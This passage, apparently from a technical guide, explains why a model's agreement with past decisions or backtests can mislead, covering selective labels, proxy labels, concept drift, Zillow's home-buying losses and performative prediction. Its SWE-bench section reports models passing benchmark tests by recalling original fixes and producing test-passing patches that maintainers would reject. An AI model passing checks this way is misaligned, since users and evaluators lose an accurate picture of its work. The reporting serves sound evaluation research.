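Suppose a bank has 1,000 old loan applications, and the model would decline 60 that its officers approved. Of those, 25 defaulted and 35 repaid, so the model avoids 25 errors and makes 35 new ones. The model would also approve 50 applicants whom the officers declined. If all 50 would have defaulted, the model makes 50 more errors. If all 50 would have repaid, it avoids 50. Overall, the model makes between 40 fewer and 60 more errors than the officers.

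This matches the general formula that D'Amour gives for the distance between the limits:

width = (1 + c) × share of cases that the staff declined and the model would approve

Here *c* is the cost of declining a good applicant, relative to the cost of approving a bad one. With equal costs and a share of 5%, the width is 10% of all applications, or 100 errors. The limits widen as the model approves more of the applicants whom staff refused.

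A team needs stronger assumptions to get an exact figure from the same records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) provides estimates for two situations. If the decision-maker saw things that aren't in the record, the data generally give only limits on that figure. The data give an exact figure if decisions depended only on recorded facts and chance, and if every kind of case had some chance of approval. The second condition fails if, for example, a bank always declines people without a fixed address, because it then has no repayment records for them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the usual corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when the record contains everything the decision-maker knew.

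### Strict and lenient decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues deal with unrecorded impressions through a method called contraction, which compares decision-makers who differ in strictness. Suppose a bank assigns applications to its officers at random. A lenient officer approves 900 of 1,000, and a strict one approves 700 of another 1,000, of whom 50 default. The bank takes the lenient officer's 900 borrowers, whose repayment records it has, and uses the model to decline the 200 with the highest predicted risk. If 40 of the remaining 700 defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

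The bank doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient officer approved everyone in the comparison. *The Selective Labels Problem* tests this method, called contraction, on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that contraction has shown algorithms outperforming some judges at reducing reoffending.

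The comparison depends on the officers receiving similar cases. Courts often come close because they assign cases to judges almost at random. At the insurer, an adjuster who investigates 15% of her claims might prove fraud in 4% of all her claims, while a colleague who investigates 5% of his proves it in 1.5%. If the company assigns claims at random, the colleague is probably missing fraud in at least 2.5% of his claims. If it sends difficult claims to its most experienced adjusters, the difference may only mean that she gets more fraudulent claims.

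Contraction also cannot estimate outcomes for applicants whom even the lenient officer declined. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using agreement among experts to fill such gaps. If every officer would decline a certain kind of applicant, the team records the missing outcome as a default. This works only when the experts are right, and it would build any prejudice they share into the training data.

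If a bank can run an experiment, a better option is the one that *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes: give officers the model's advice on a random half of new applications, while they continue to make every decision. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000, officers without advice approve 600 applicants, of whom 60 default, and officers with advice approve 650, of whom 62 default. Because the groups are alike on average, the advice led to 48 more good loans and 2 more bad ones. The bank can work this out without knowing what would have happened to the declined applicants. However, the experiment measures how officers do with the model's help, and gives only a range for how the model would do alone.

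### Reject inference in credit scoring

Lenders have worked on this problem longer than most organisations, because they train credit-scoring models on approved borrowers but use them to assess everyone who applies. Their main remedy is reject inference: estimating how declined applicants would have behaved and adding them to the training data.

One method, augmentation, gives extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble declined applicants. It assumes that two people with the same recorded details are equally likely to default, even if an officer approved one and declined the other. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that no empirical study of augmentation has found a significant improvement.

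Another method models approval and default together and allows unrecorded factors to affect both. It assumes that those factors follow a joint normal distribution, and the correction can be wrong if they don't. Carhart and colleagues tried this type of correction on their mutual fund data and found that a wrongly specified model may be a serious concern.

In the most relevant case, officers declined people for unrecorded reasons that also affect repayment. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that reject inference then rests entirely on expert judgement, which nobody can test against the data.

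*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small Malaysian businesses, trained a model on approved applicants and used it to score 264 declined ones. The model rated none of them low-risk. The study takes this as evidence that the refusals were justified and that the model will work on new kinds of applicants. But none of the 264 got a loan, so there are no repayment records to check the scores against. The model learned from the lender's past decisions, so it may repeat the lender's mistakes, which would make the check circular.

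Correcting the evaluation may help more than correcting the training data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) tested both and found that correcting the training data through reject inference had only modest potential to improve a scoring model. A method for estimating how the model would perform on all applicants, including those whose outcomes are missing, was more useful. When lenders used it to decide what share of applicants to accept, the results suggested a profit gain of about 8%. To check these estimates directly, a lender would have to approve a small random sample of the applicants it normally declines and record whether they repay.

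## When is agreement with past decisions mistaken for being right?

An organisation can recover every missing case and still have wrong answers in its records. The insurer's agreement score measures only how well the model reproduces the adjusters' decisions, so repeating their mistakes raises the score. The measures of overfitting cannot detect these mistakes, and Bailey and colleagues warn that their method does not evaluate whether a backtest is correct.

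Trading rules partly avoid this problem because they are judged by profit, which is measured separately from anyone's past decisions. A simulated profit still depends on assumptions about costs and about whether the trades would have moved the price. A financial version of the insurer's test would train a model on a fund manager's old trades and count how many it repeats, but a high count would not show that the trades made money.

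The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with the same problem when a company compares a new medical test with an older, imperfect one. In 2007 guidance, it tells companies to report such results as "percent agreement". It reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity", the usual terms for accuracy, for comparisons with the patient's true condition. Two tests can agree and both be wrong. Agreement will be poor if the new test is either worse or much better than the old one, and the FDA says no statistical method can determine which is true.

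### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose the insurer either pays or refuses each claim, and 85% of its past decisions were right. A model agrees with 95% of those decisions. On the other 5%, the adjuster and the model disagree, so exactly one of them is right. The model is therefore right on between 80% of all claims, if the adjuster was right in every disagreement, and 90%, if the model was.

Another model might agree with only 85% of past decisions but differ from the adjusters exactly where they were wrong. It would always be right, yet its agreement score would be ten points lower.

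The general formula is

model's accuracy = p + (1 − a)(2q − 1)

Here *p* is the share of past decisions that were right, *a* is the agreement score, and *q* is the share of disagreements in which the model is right. The model beats the adjusters only if *q* is above one half. With *p* at 85%, the possible range for each score is:

| Agreement score | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
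|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 80% | 90% |
| 91% | 76% | 94% |
| 85% | 70% | 100% |
| 60% | 45% | 75% |

The same limits apply when there are three possible answers, such as pay, investigate or deny, but the adjuster and the model can then disagree and both be wrong.

An agreement score of 95% means that the model's accuracy is within five percentage points of the adjusters' accuracy. A team can't work out the adjusters' accuracy from the records alone, so if it treats 95% as the model's accuracy, it is assuming that its staff never made mistakes.

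A useless model can also get a high overall score when one answer is much more common than the other. If adjusters refuse 5% of claims, a model that pays every claim agrees with them 95% of the time. For this reason, the FDA discourages companies from reporting overall agreement on its own. The insurer should report the model's agreement rate separately for claims the adjusters paid and claims they refused.

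### When the record measures something else

Sometimes the recorded answer is accurate but stands in for a different quantity that nobody recorded. Researchers call such an answer a proxy label. A well-known example comes from an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The extra care was meant for patients with complex health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year.

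The algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But at the score above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients' care costs about $1,800 a year less than that of equally sick white patients, so a model that predicts costs correctly underestimates how sick Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the difference in illness between Black and white patients with the same score would raise the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

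The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different labels. The highest-risk 3% of patients were 14.1% Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The patients the cost model chose accounted for 16.5% of all costs, and those the illness model chose accounted for 12.1%. A backtest scored on costs would have ranked the cost model higher, and a larger holdout would only have made that ranking more certain.

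The insurer would have a similar problem if it trained a model to estimate damage from past settlements. Suppose two customers had identical roof damage, and the one who hired a lawyer got $9,000 while the other accepted $6,000. The model would learn to estimate less damage when the customer has no lawyer.

### Tests that come from merged code

The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks, also come from the record, even though a computer can run them on a proposed fix, which makes them seem more objective than the answer key in insurance. Programmers wrote most of these tests to check the particular fix that their project accepted.

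OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test, for example, loads a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description does not mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not describe. One accepted change had repaired three faults in a mathematical function, but the task described only one.

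The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole set. OpenAI chose the hardest tasks to review, so flaws are probably rarer in the rest. The flaws it found matter most when comparing strong models, which solve nearly all the other tasks.

A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 scored higher because it knew the record better. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, and the model noted in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it.

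A fix can also pass the tests even though the project would reject it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to failing to fix the reported problem (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change).

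METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, though they judged about 85% to be at least four-fifths of the way to an acceptable change. METR therefore divided the AI patches' approval rate by 0.68, but the corrected rate was still 24 percentage points below the rate at which the AI patches passed the tests.

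The comparison is limited because the newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. The maintainers also reviewed old issues without their usual automated checks. But inconsistency among maintainers cannot alone explain the gap, because the correction already allows for it.

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix in only one task. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed.

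### Language models trained on company decisions

Some recent studies of language models treat a company's records as the truth. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight model on millions of warranty claims to recommend a repair based on a customer's complaint and its cause. In about 80% of the evaluated cases, the recommendation was nearly identical to the repair in the company's records, which Mo and colleagues call the "ground-truth" repair.

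A model's agreement with past repair decisions is good evidence that it has learned the company's practice, including its categories and style of writing. It doesn't show that the repairs were necessary. If mechanics often replaced an air-conditioning compressor when a cheap seal would have been enough, the model would recommend compressors and score well.

*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same assumption about loans, treating the recorded approval or denial as the correct label. In one case, the original model approved an application that the lender had denied, while the fine-tuned model denied it because the applicant's income was too low. Experts preferred the fine-tuned model's explanations in 24 of 30 pairs, but they were judging the quality of the explanations, so this is weak evidence that the decisions were right. A model trained to match a lender's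 decisions may also get better at justifying the lender's mistakes.

A model can pick up wrong decisions without training, by reading similar past cases before it decides. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested this with 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and other claims. They showed the model the written policy and three past cases nearly identical to the request, and varied only the decisions recorded for those cases.

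In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts. It never approved it when three similar cases were labelled "deny", and always did when the same cases were labelled "approve". Across all requests, switching the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 39.1 percentage points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points.

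Yao and colleagues found no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest models they tested. The facts of the past cases still influenced these models after the researchers removed the labels, but in the opposite direction. When the past cases involved guests who had no water at all, the models treated ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience.

A backtest may count copied errors as successes. If the insurer's model looks up three wrongly refused claims and refuses a fourth that the adjuster also wrongly refused, the backtest will record a match. The team could repeat Yao and colleagues' experiment on its own model by reversing some stored decisions and counting how many recommendations change.

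### Equal scores, different models

Two models with the same agreement score may have learned different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Because these models do equally well on the test, which one a team gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

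Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the original images poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

The same thing happened with ten models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard one, but D'Amour and colleagues calculated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

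Two models that each agree with the insurer's adjusters on 91% of claims could disagree with each other on as many as 18%. One might refuse a claim because the policy excludes flood damage, and the other because the claim came from a particular postcode. Both rules would score well if the adjusters' refusals were concentrated in that postcode.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check whether a model meets a specific requirement instead of measuring its average performance. The insurer could change only the customer's name or postcode, where these have no bearing on cover, and check that the recommendation stays the same. It could then add an exclusion to the policy and check that the recommendation changes. The insurer can run these tests without knowing whether the original decision was right, but they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

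### Finding an independent standard

To estimate how often the model is right, the insurer needs a standard that is independent of the adjusters' original decisions, such as the written rules. *InsClaimBench* (2026) breaks 3,780 car, property and health insurance cases into 86,656 judgements about individual rules. It scores a model on those judgements, the payout decision and the amount, and changes facts to test whether the model's answer changes as it should. The six models it tested became less reliable at each step towards the final payout. This approach works only as far as the rules settle the case.

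Where the rules leave room for judgement, experts can decide old claims again. They shouldn't see the original decision or the model's recommendation, because either could sway them. The FDA likewise advises companies to build an expert standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens. OpenAI used a weaker version of this approach in its later audit of SWE-bench Pro. Five engineers judged each suspect task before consulting the automated analysis. The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, while the automated review marked 200.

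Several experts are better than one if their mistakes are independent. If each of three experts is right 85% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if all three learned from the same manual and it contains an error, asking more experts who learned from it won't help, so at least one should come from outside the claims department.

The team can also use later outcomes to mark the model's answers, although facts from after the as-of date must stay out of the model's input. A successful appeal or a court ruling may show that a refusal was wrong. This evidence is one-sided, because customers appeal against refusals and never against payments they should not have received. Most customers whose claims were wrongly refused may not appeal either.

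The insurer can also use its known mistakes as test cases. Suppose it has 200 refusals that it later reversed, and a model refuses 150 of them again. The model has repeated three-quarters of these mistakes, however well it agrees with the rest of the archive. A model that pays every claim would get all 200 right, so the test also needs refusals that were upheld on appeal. The test covers only the kinds of mistake that someone has already discovered.

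### Reviewing only the disagreements

The cheapest method is to have experts review only the cases where the model and the record differ. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) provides figures that show both this method's value and its bias. Wang fine-tuned a small model on 11,600 recorded decisions from home-care agency software that decides whether to offer an open shift to each available caregiver. A larger language model, GPT-5.4-nano, made those decisions, but the arithmetic would be the same if staff had made them.

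On 880 held-out cases, the small model agreed with the record 803 times, or 91.3%. A professional scheduler judged the 77 disagreements without knowing which decision was whose, and sided with the small model in 48 and with the record in 29. For a yes-or-no decision, this is enough to show that the small model was right in 19 more cases than the record, or 2.2% of the total.

The cases in which the small model and the record disagreed are not enough to show how often either was right. The two agreed in 803 of 880 cases, and the small model was right in 48 of the others. If Wang had counted every agreement as correct, the small model's accuracy would have been 96.7%. But Wang also had the scheduler judge 115 of the agreements. Scaling the results up to all 803 implies that both were wrong in about 70, which puts the small model's estimated accuracy at 88.8% and the record's at 86.6%.

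The FDA warns companies against checking only the cases in which tests disagree, and recommends that they also check at least some of the cases in which the tests agree. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro may have a similar gap, because engineers reviewed only the 286 of 731 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. Its estimate leaves out any flaws in the other tasks.

The scheduler's judgements also revealed an error that the agreement score had missed. Measured against the record, the small model wrongly approved caregivers about as often as GPT-5.4-nano did when it repeated the task. Measured against the scheduler's judgements, it approved 27.3% of the caregivers who should have been rejected, compared with 19.9% in the record. However, it wrongly rejected far fewer suitable caregivers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a bad match harms the client.

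All these figures rely on one scheduler's judgement, so when the scheduler is mistaken, a model that disagrees is marked wrong. Wang adds that people generally approach fewer caregivers than language models do, even when all the caregivers are suitable.

### When consistency is the goal

Agreement scores are the right measure when past practice defines the right answer. If a support team sends billing questions to one office and refund questions to another, a model that does the same is correct, because the division is only a convention. The same applies to house style, file names and many accounting codes.

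Some decisions also have no single right answer. Three people who had not helped write Yao and colleagues' requests judged 40 of them using only the policy, which did not directly settle 35. An insurer may reasonably care more about treating customers with similar damage alike than about which of two defensible answers they get. Following precedent is one way to keep those answers consistent.

But the record itself may be inconsistent. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted. When Wang reran GPT-5.4-nano on 150 of its own prompts, it gave the same answer as before in only 72.7% of cases.

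Such inconsistency limits how often a model can be expected to match past decisions. A process that gives its usual answer 84% of the time will match itself in about 73% of cases, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A model that always gave the usual answer would match a single past decision only 84% of the time. Wang's small model scored 91.3%, above this limit, so the record must differ from the repeated runs. Wang had removed rejections that did not cite a serious conflict, which probably left decisions that were easier to predict.

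The insurer can measure how often its adjusters agree by giving the same 300 old claims to two of them, working separately. If they agree on 80% of the claims, a model that agrees with past decisions on 91% may be relying on information the adjusters couldn't see, such as a note added to the file later.

If consistency is the goal, the team should also test it directly by giving the model pairs of claims that differ only in irrelevant details and counting how often the answers match. A model could agree with 91% of past decisions because it has learned that one regional office is strict and another is lenient. It would then treat otherwise identical claims differently, as the offices did.

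Agreement scores have two further uses, even if some past decisions were wrong. They show how much a new model could change, since one that agrees with past decisions on 95% of claims would alter at most 5% of decisions if the cases stay similar. They can also rule out a bad model. If the adjusters were right on at least 85% of claims, a model that agrees with them on only 60% can't be right on more than 75%.

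## What happens when conditions change after the data were collected?

A model's score on past cases indicates how well it will do on future ones only if conditions stay similar. Even if the insurer's archive were complete, with correct decisions and no facts learned after those decisions were made, its model could still do badly in 2027 because repair prices, customers or policies had changed.

A regime is a period in which the relation between inputs and correct answers stays roughly the same. A regime can change overnight, as with a new law, or over several years, as with rising wages. A model's score can also fall when that relation holds but the model receives different kinds of cases, so it makes sense to treat the two problems together.

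### New cases, new answers and new rules

Suppose the insurer starts to receive many more claims for electric cars. The right decision on each kind of claim stays the same, but the mix changes. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, call this covariate shift. If the model is right on 95% of claims for petrol cars and 70% of those for electric cars, its accuracy falls from 92.5% to 87.5% when electric cars go from 10% to 30% of claims. The team can calculate this fall in advance if the archive has enough electric-car claims to estimate the 70% reliably.

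Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input. In 2019 an adjuster might rightly have questioned a $14,000 bill for a small roof, because most such roofs cost $9,000. By 2023 higher wages and material prices had made $14,000 normal. A model trained mostly on the older files would keep flagging honest customers. Adjusting for the mix of claims wouldn't help, because the old decisions about such bills no longer apply.

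The insurer can also change the right answers itself. Suppose that from 1 January 2022 its policies stop covering slow leaks. An adjuster who paid a leak claim in December and refused an identical one under a new policy in January was right both times. Because the insurer knows the date and wording of the change, it can relabel the older leak claims before training or leave them out. It can also give the model the policy that applied to each claim, but this helps only if the model applies the policy's text. A model that has merely learned that leak claims usually get paid will keep approving them.

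### Why more data from one regime does not help

The insurer's 100,000 test claims measure accuracy under the conditions of 2024 and 2025 very precisely. They contain almost no information about how much accuracy would change under other conditions. If a model's accuracy varies at random from one regime to another, the typical gap between its test score and its accuracy in the next regime is

√( s² (1 + 1/R) + v/n )

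Here *s* is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across regimes, R is the number of regimes in the test data, and *n* is the number of test claims, spread evenly over those regimes. The variance of a single result is *v*, about 0.08 for a model that is right 91% of the time. Suppose *s* is 5 percentage points. If all the claims come from one regime, the typical gap is 7.1 points, whether there are 100,000 claims or a million. Data from three regimes would reduce it to 5.8 points, but no amount of data from any number of regimes would bring it below 5. A team with data from a single regime also can't estimate *s*, so it can't tell how far off its score might be.

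Running more tests on the same archive doesn't solve this. The insurer has files from 2018 to 2025, and its leak rule changed at the start of 2022. The team could train a model on the files up to the end of each year and test it on each later year, which gives 28 pairs of training and test periods. Sixteen of those pairs cross the rule change, but they all measure the effect of the same event, so they give only one observation of how this kind of model performs after a rule change. The next change might add a type of cover instead of removing one.

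The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) can't account for changes after its last block of data, and it barely tests for changes within the data. Suppose another rule changed halfway through the insurer's two-year holdout. In 68 of the 70 splits, the four blocks used to choose a configuration include weeks from before and after the change, so the winner was chosen partly on its performance under the new rule. Only the other two splits test whether a configuration chosen under one set of rules still ranks well under the other.

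### How much accuracy models lose

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) used the term AI "aging" for a model's gradual loss of quality after training. They described its main patterns in four standard machine-learning models, using data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather.

Holzinger and Colletti compared a wider range of models on three dated collections. The models had to identify the student's sex in 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, predict the star rating of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and predict the subject of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025. For each collection, Holzinger and Colletti trained about 20 models on everything up to a given period, then tested each one, without updating it, on held-out data from that period and on all later periods.

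The table compares two of the portrait models. The convolutional network builds its answer from small local details, while the plain network treats the image as a list of pixels.

| Model | Trained on photos up to | Accuracy in the last training year | Accuracy in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | Average of all end years | 92.7% | 79.0% |
| Small plain network | Average of all end years | 69.4% | 62.3% |
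| Large convolutional network | 1944 | 97.1% | 80.2% |
| Small plain network | 1944 | 65.8% | 57.9% |
| Large convolutional network | 1978 | 85.9% | 91.4% |
| Small plain network | 1978 | 67.9% | 69.4% |

As with ImageNet, the model with the best held-out score was usually still the right choice for later data, but its score overstated how well it would do. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that this model is often the least robust afterwards, because it relies on details specific to its period, such as hairstyles. Among the portrait models, the convolutional network did lose more accuracy than the plain one, but it was still about 17 points ahead in later years. That lead disappeared in the years furthest from training, when every portrait model was close to guessing. For reviews, the two models with the lowest errors in the training period also had the lowest errors later, although those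 errors rose by 13% and 17%.

The rows for 1978 show that accuracy doesn't always fall. Most models trained up to that year did better on later photographs than on those from 1978. One likely reason is that earlier models had never seen the fashions of the 1960s and 1970s, while later models had. The 1978 photographs may also have been unusually hard to classify. A change in score over time therefore reflects both the age of the model and the difficulty of the new cases.

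Performance also held up on the scientific papers. Most models had an average AUROC across subjects of 97% to 98% in the training period and lost only about three points later. Holzinger and Colletti explain that the models all used a language model that had learned the vocabulary of later papers. It dates from 2019, so a classifier "trained up to 2005" was using knowledge from up to 14 years later, which is the same leak through a model's weights described earlier.

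### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, which runs US property websites, began buying homes directly from their owners in 2018. It renovated and resold them, so it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing this business, Zillow Offers. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the company had used historical data and many simulations to test whether it could forecast prices accurately enough. Its target was to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on resold homes. It made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth.

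House prices were still rising at the time. Allen Parker, the finance chief, said the company's forecasting had not kept up with rapid price rises in the first half of the year, and that the rises then slowed significantly. The company ended up with homes that had cost more than it expected to sell them for.

A forecast can be wrong about one house or about the whole market. Zillow's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*) gives a median error of 7.26% for the company's public estimates of the current value of homes not for sale. If such errors were independent, they would nearly cancel out over 5,000 homes, leaving an average error of about 0.15%. An error about the direction of the market doesn't cancel out, because it affects every home in the same way. A simulation on millions of past sales can measure errors about single houses very well, but it contains few turning points in the market.

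Zillow's growth made such an error more expensive. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), so it held far more homes as price growth slowed.

The homes Zillow bought may also have differed from those in its simulations. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it. Owners know about problems, such as damp and noisy neighbours, that a model may miss, so they were probably more likely to accept when Zillow had offered too much. A test on all past sales would not include this effect.

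Nobody outside Zillow can say how much of its loss came from the model. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before tax in 2021, when Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $407.9 million, but the division had already lost $320.3 million in 2020. In its annual report, Zillow blamed unpredictable prices, limited capacity, the pandemic and shortages of labour and supplies, but did not break down the loss by cause. It also explained that it set prices using in-person evaluations as well as algorithms.

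Investors who sued Zillow alleged that managers had overruled the model, raising its offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors, and that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, according to court rulings attached to the company's petition to the US Supreme Court (Zillow, 2026). If the allegations are true, increases near 7% could account for a loss of 5% to 7% per home even if the forecasts had been right. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

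### When the model itself changes the conditions

Using a model can also cause changes that make its training data out of date. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Patterns in past economic data can break down once a government bases policy on them, because people respond to the policy. For example, past data may show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers will come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and the pattern may disappear. Similarly, the returns of the published stock predictors described earlier fell as investors traded on them.

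Using a model sometimes makes it more accurate. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research on the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned the idea into a theory of machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A model θ* is performatively stable if

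θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss on cases drawn from D(θ*)

When people act on the predictions of a model θ*, the cases that arise follow a distribution D(θ*). The model is stable if it is the best one for that distribution. Retraining a stable model on the new cases would not change it. An ordinary backtest measures loss on cases from before anybody used the model.

Suppose 12% of a certain type of roofing claim are fraudulent when the insurer investigates none. The insurer then starts investigating in proportion to the fraud rate its model predicts, and some fraudsters stop trying, so the actual rate becomes 12% minus half the predicted rate. A model trained on the old data predicts 12%, and the actual rate drops to 6%. The team retrains the model, which now predicts 6%, and the actual rate rises to 9%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates converge on 8%, where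 they stay.

If fraudsters react three times as strongly, repeated retraining never converges. A prediction of 12% drives fraud to zero, so the next model predicts zero, the investigations stop and fraud returns to 12%. Perdomo and colleagues worked out the conditions under which repeated retraining converges. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) calls such conditions severely limiting. It proves that stability is possible without them if an algorithm keeps updating and its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model.

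A stable model may still be a poor choice for the insurer. In the first example, the original model's prediction of 12% looked badly wrong only because it kept the actual fraud rate at 6%. Retraining the model made its predictions more accurate but raised fraud to 8%. The 12% was a correct forecast of the fraud rate without the model, which *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) treats as a separate quantity, the baseline. To keep measuring the baseline, the insurer would have to go on handling some claims without the model.

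The model's output also ends up in later training data. Suppose adjusters accept its recommendation unchecked on 80% of claims and decide the other 20% themselves, agreeing with it 91% of the time as before. Its agreement score on the new files will be 80% + 0.2 × 91%, or 98.2%, although the model has not changed. A new version trained on those files will mostly learn to copy the current one. The insurer should therefore record which decisions followed a recommendation and have adjusters decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's recommendation.

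### What a team can do beforehand

The easiest check is to report scores by period. The insurer's 91% could be the average of 94% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. With about 50,000 claims a year, a six-point difference is too large to be chance, and 88% would be a better first guess for 2026 than 91%. Walk-forward tests repeatedly train on the past and test on the period that follows, which produces such scores for the whole archive.

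The team can also test across breaks it knows about. It could train a model on claims from before the leak rule changed and test it on leak claims from the first months afterwards, once with the new policy in the file and once without. This gives only one observation of a change, but it measures the damage when damage is likely, whereas an average over two years would hide a bad first quarter. Testing across other kinds of break, such as a large storm or a jump in the price of timber, would add more observations.

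Stress tests cover changes that haven't happened yet. The team could take 500 honest repair claims, raise every bill by 30% and state in each file that prices in the area have risen by that much. If the model starts flagging them as inflated, it has learned old prices instead of how to compare a bill with current ones. Some stress tests need no model. Zillow's average selling price for a home in 2021 was $387,600. If it held 10,000 homes worth that much each, every percentage point by which it overestimated future prices would cost it about $39 million. Calculations like this show how bad a change could be, but not how likely it is.

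After launch, the team can use a drift alarm, which alerts them when a measurement moves outside its usual range. An alarm on inputs, such as the average repair bill or the share of electric cars, can go off within days, but it will miss a change in the right answers if the claims themselves look the same. An alarm on results can catch that change, but only after someone has established what the right answers were.

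Suppose experts check a random 100 claims each week, and the model is normally right on 90% of them. An alarm that sounds whenever the weekly score is below 84% will go off by chance about once a year. Lowering the limit to 81% reduces false alarms to about one every ten years, but it also delays real ones. If true accuracy falls to 84%, the alarm takes a little over two weeks on average to sound with the 84% limit and about six weeks with the 81% limit. Checking more claims each week can reduce both false alarms and delays, but it takes more of the experts' time.

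Adding more alarms brings back the problem of many trials. A team that sets 20 independent alarms, one for each type of claim, at the stricter-looking 84% limit should expect about 21 false alarms a year. People who get a false alarm every two or three weeks tend to stop investigating them.

The team also needs to decide before launch what it will do when an alarm is real. A withdrawal rule might be that if audited accuracy is below 85% for two months in a row, adjusters decide every claim themselves until the team finds the cause. The rule should name the person who can order the withdrawal. Without such a rule, the people who built the model will be under pressure to explain away a bad month.

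The rule should also cover results that are surprisingly good. Zillow's profit of 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 was nearly three times the upper limit of its target range, so its forecasts were already badly wrong, though in the profitable direction. A rule that slowed purchases whenever results were above or below the range would have applied before the losses began. Instead, Parker said, the company had decided to grow after its first-quarter results.

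Withdrawing a model also requires people who can take over its work. If the insurer's model decides 30,000 claims a year and an adjuster can handle 1,000, the insurer needs about 30 adjusters to replace the model. If the insurer has let them go, it will have to keep using a model it no longer trusts or leave customers waiting.

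## Which tests on past data deserve trust, and for what?

Before a model goes live, an organisation can test it only on past cases. A validation protocol is a fixed procedure for deciding which of those cases train the model and which test it. Each protocol estimates something slightly different and misses some of the errors described so far.

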